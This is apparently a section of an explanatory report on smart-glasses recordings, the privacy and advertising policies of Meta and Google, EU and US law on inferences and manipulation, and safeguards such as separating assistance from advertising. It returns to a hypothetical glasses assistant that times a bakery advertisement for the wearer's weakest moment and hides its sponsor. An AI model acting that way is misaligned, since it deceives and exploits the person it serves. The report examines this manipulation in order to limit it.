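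There is some evidence that AI could do this. PIP-ToM was nearly as good as people at judging whether one simulated person meant to help or hinder another. But the test questions contained some clues, and a real salesman tries to hide his aims. The assistant's owner may also have aims to hide. An assistant funded by bakeries could warn the woman about a pushy salesman without telling her who paid for its advice.

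## Who collects first-person data and which rules limit its use

Whether an assistant may use its wearer's moments of weakness to sell her things depends on who holds the recordings and how the law lets them use those recordings. At the end of 2026, most first-person recordings come from consumer glasses, people who film their work to train robots, and research projects.

### Where the recordings come from

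EssilorLuxottica, which makes glasses with Meta, sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. Smart glasses shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 54% higher than a year earlier, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. Google's glasses, developed with Samsung, go on sale on 10 December 2026, starting at $395. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* lists 12 models, eight of them from Chinese makers, so the policies of Meta and Google cover only part of the market.

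Robot developers often pay for their footage. In 2025, the robot maker Figure arranged with the property company Brookfield to record everyday activity in Brookfield's buildings. In 2026, the delivery company DoorDash began paying couriers to film chores such as washing dishes. These people know they are filming for an AI developer. But a factory worker may find it hard to refuse an employer who wants footage, and a courier's children may walk into the shot.

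University projects usually need an ethics board's approval and signed consent from the camera wearers. There are far fewer of these projects than smart glasses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* lists ten datasets that were recorded with glasses or similar devices, or are useful for the same tasks.

The risk of manipulation differs between these sources. A video of a courier washing up can teach a model how people behave, but a robot developer who trains on it will probably never deal with that courier again. A glasses maker can infer something about a wearer and use it to influence her a second later.

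### What Meta and Google do with the images

When a wearer asks Meta's assistant about something in front of her, the glasses take a picture for it to analyse. According to Meta's help page, as described in *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026), a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences" determines whether Meta stores such images, lets people review them and trains its models on them. *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that the wearer has to opt out. The setting covers only pictures. *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) adds that Meta still keeps voice interactions, which the owner has to delete separately.

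Meta's advertising policy is broader. The company announced in October 2025 that, starting in December, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see. In its example, a chat about hiking leads to advertisements for boots. Meta excluded sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and the change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, someone who asks her glasses to recommend a bakery could see more posts about baked goods in her feed.

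Meta is also bringing Private Processing to its glasses. This system uses secure cloud computing to protect personal data during tasks and in storage, according to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta can't train in the usual way on data it can't read, so the protection will depend on how many of the assistant's tasks run inside the system.

Google made stronger promises in November 2026. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction, indicator lights and encrypted data among the protections. When a wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses are supposed to remove bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. According to *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google keeps these images out of the user's Gemini History, AI training and ad targeting.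 A light shows when the wearer is taking photos or video, and sensors should block recording if the wearer covers it. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks this agreement. Pogorelec notes that the redaction and tamper detection are design intentions, and recommends testing them before relying on them.

The redaction applies only to questions for Gemini. If the woman films her guest in the kitchen and saves the video, the guest's face stays in it, KSL reports.

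Redaction also doesn't hide what the wearer wants. Even with every face removed, the image still shows the buns she is looking at. Google's promise, as reported, is about what the camera captures, rather than what Gemini writes about it, such as "you seem tempted by the cinnamon buns". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) deals separately with how long the company keeps data from Gemini and whether chats inform advertising. A promise that also covered conclusions drawn from images would protect her better.

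### The senators' questions about bystanders

The people a wearer looks at can't change the settings on her glasses. At the end of October 2026, the US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about this problem. They cited Meta's own disclosures that it may use images from the glasses' AI features to train its systems, with help from human reviewers. In the letter, quoted at length in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026), they call the use of intimate images for AI development an invasion of privacy when the people shown haven't consented, "as is inherently the case for most bystanders".

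They distinguish between a worker who looks at someone's picture to provide a service she requested and a stranger who looks at it to train a model, which she never asked for. Swedish journalists reported in March that workers in Kenya were labelling uncensored footage from Meta's glasses, some of it sexual. More than 70 people have since sued Meta. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that they say they often didn't know their glasses had captured the images.

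The senators asked which images Meta uses for training, what safeguards it has, and whether people can have their biometric and other data deleted. They gave the company until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Senator Markey's office (2026) published an earlier letter in March asking how Meta would get consent to facial recognition from every person in view, including bystanders.

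A letter from two senators creates no legal duty, and none of the questions Cole describes is about what Meta's models infer. If Meta deleted every picture of the baker behind the window but kept a note that he looks exhausted on Fridays, it could truthfully say that it held no images of him.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act covers some inferences and some of their uses. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have been liable for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

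One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique substantially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company doesn't have to intend the distortion. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of her age, disability, or social or economic situation.

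The advertisement outside the bakery meets some of these conditions. The assistant held it back until she was least able to resist, and she might otherwise have gone home without buying a bun. But it is hard to call buying a bun a significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, say that common and legitimate advertising isn't manipulative in itself, but also that harm can build up over time, so a year of such evenings might be judged differently. The Act doesn't list tiredness alone as a protected vulnerability.

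The third relevant ban is on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines. It may cover a system that warns of danger, but it doesn't cover one that monitors staff for burnout. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving, so it doesn't apply to an employer who uses software to detect frustration in the wording of emails.

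The EU AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but its ban on such systems at work and school mentions only emotions. A system that infers a shopper's intention from her pulse and gaze could fit the definition without being banned. It would count as high-risk and be subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027. A separate duty to tell people that such a system is analysing them has applied since August 2026.

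It isn't clear how broadly "intentions" applies, because the examples in the recitals are all feelings, such as anger, shame and amusement. The recitals also exclude physical states, including fatigue, so using the glasses to infer from the woman's yawns that she is tired isn't emotion recognition. Using them to infer from her pulse that she is excited by the buns probably is, but inferring the same thing from her saying "those look amazing" isn't, because the meaning of her words isn't biometric data. The definition therefore leaves out what people say, which is one of the best sources of information about their goals.

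| What the glasses do | Do the EU's bans forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Show her a bakery's advertisement when she is tired and tempted | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| Deceive her into buying things every night until she can't pay her rent | Probably, because the harm adds up |
| Work out that she is in debt and offer costly loans when she is most desperate | Probably, because this exploits her economic situation |
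| Infer from her pulse at work that she is frustrated, and tell her manager | Yes, unless the reason is medical or safety |
| Infer from her pulse that the buns excite her, and tell the bakery | No, but someone must tell her about the system |
| Infer from a factory worker's hands which part he will pick up next | No, because this isn't an emotion |

### Data-protection law and inferences

Data-protection law applies to far more inferences, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions and guesses. Its definition of profiling explicitly includes predicting personal preferences, interests and behaviour. "Tempted by buns at six o'clock" is therefore personal data if the company can link it to the woman, even if it has deleted the video.

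The company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for making and keeping this inference. If it inferred her goal to help her, it can't simply reuse the inference for an unrelated purpose. She can ask to see the data and have mistakes corrected. She can also object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop, whatever its own interests. But she has to know about the profiling before she can object. If she has freely agreed to advertising based on what her glasses capture, the GDPR doesn't forbid the bakery's advertisement.

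Inferences about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation have stronger protection than inferences about ordinary preferences, such as a liking for buns. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this stronger protection also covers data that reveal such things only indirectly. If the glasses record her checking the sugar content of every packet and the company infers that she has diabetes, it will usually need her explicit consent to use that inference.

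The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so a woman who films her own kitchen for herself usually has no duties under it. A company that processes the footage for its own purposes does have duties, both to her and to any guest who appears in it.

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or behaviour, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see them. Illinois has a stricter law on biometric data, but it covers data such as face scans and voiceprints. A company that needs the baker's consent to scan his face could still record how often he yawns without breaking that law.

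Venues can also make their own rules. Several UK venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted smart glasses, according to Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026). Such a rule at the bakery would protect its staff and customers from cameras, but it wouldn't help the woman, because the advertisement reaches her on the pavement.

### AI developers' own thresholds

Some AI developers have set their own limits. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines the capabilities that require extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. DeepMind describes this part as exploratory.

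OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the main risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had included it. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four kinds of severe risk, one of which is harmful manipulation, including through personalised targeting. Google signed the code and Meta declined, though the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

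These thresholds were written for disasters, so none of them would stop an advertisement for a bun. They also apply mainly to models, while much of the danger to the woman outside the bakery comes from the product built around the model. A model could pass a manipulation test in a text chat and then be put into glasses with a pulse sensor and an advertising contract. Unless the developer repeats the test with those additions, it hasn't tested the system the woman encounters.

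### Which safeguards would help outside the bakery

Each safeguard weakens a different reason to worry about glasses: what their data reveal, how much that helps someone trying to persuade people, or who profits from it.

Processing footage on the glasses keeps a company from building a record that it could sell or search later. This reduces the incentive to collect footage but doesn't remove it. The glasses could download fifty advertisements each morning and choose when to show one without sending anything back. A bakery could then pay for each sale without learning who the customer was. On-device processing is also hard to provide currently. According to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, large multimodal models still need more computing power than wearable processors offer, so glasses do lighter work themselves and send demanding tasks to the cloud. Secure cloud systems such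 as Private Processing, or Google's Private AI Compute, which isn't yet available on its glasses, could offer some of the same protection, but a program that selects advertisements could run inside them too.

Discarding inferred goals after use limits what a company can learn about a user over time. If it deletes each evening's glance at the biscuits, it can't discover that she looks at them every night at eleven. But this does little to stop the assistant from inferring her temptation at the bakery and exploiting it within seconds. Deleting everything would also erase her plan on Monday to save money, and with it the reminder about the soup. A better rule would keep what she has told the assistant and delete what it has guessed, unless she confirms the guess. The company would have to apply the rule before training as well, because removing information from a trained model is much harder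 than deleting it from a database.

Showing wearers what the assistant has inferred lets them correct it. The woman could point out that her guest was the one who kept reaching for the tea. This protects wearers less well against manipulation. Telling people about the sensing didn't clearly protect them in the pulse experiment, and warnings and "Sponsored" labels did little to protect the e-book readers. Few people will check a list of inferences after a long shift, and correcting the profile also makes it more accurate for advertisers. Google concedes in *Evolving expectations of what's possible* that notices, consents and dashboards "can't be the whole solution".

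Separating assistance from advertising addresses the incentive directly and is the most promising of these measures for the bakery case. The assistant could still infer that she is tempted and use this to remind her of her plan, but the system that chooses advertisements would never receive the inference. The separation has to cover summaries, predictions and the timing of messages as well as images. It also has to cover commissions, since a company that earns a share of each sale has a reason to make its assistant recommend buns even without an advertising system. Outsiders could check for leaks with two test accounts whose wearers behave identically, except that only one stops outside the bakery. If that wearer then sees more advertisements for buns than the other over many repetitions, the inference has probably reached the advertising system.

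Testing for manipulation before release could show whether first-person data make influence more effective, which is the least certain part of the argument. The test should use the finished product, with its sensors and commercial instructions. One group's assistant would receive accurate readings of their own pulse and gaze, a second group's would receive somebody else's readings, and a third group's would receive none. If the first two groups bought equally often, the accuracy of the readings would not explain any difference from the third.

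If 10% of people buy a bun without the readings and 12% buy one with them, such a test would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Yet if 7 million wearers each passed a bakery once a day, the same difference would mean 140,000 extra buns sold daily. The researchers should also ask buyers the next morning whether they wish they had walked past, because sales alone don't show whether the suggestion was welcome or took advantage of them.
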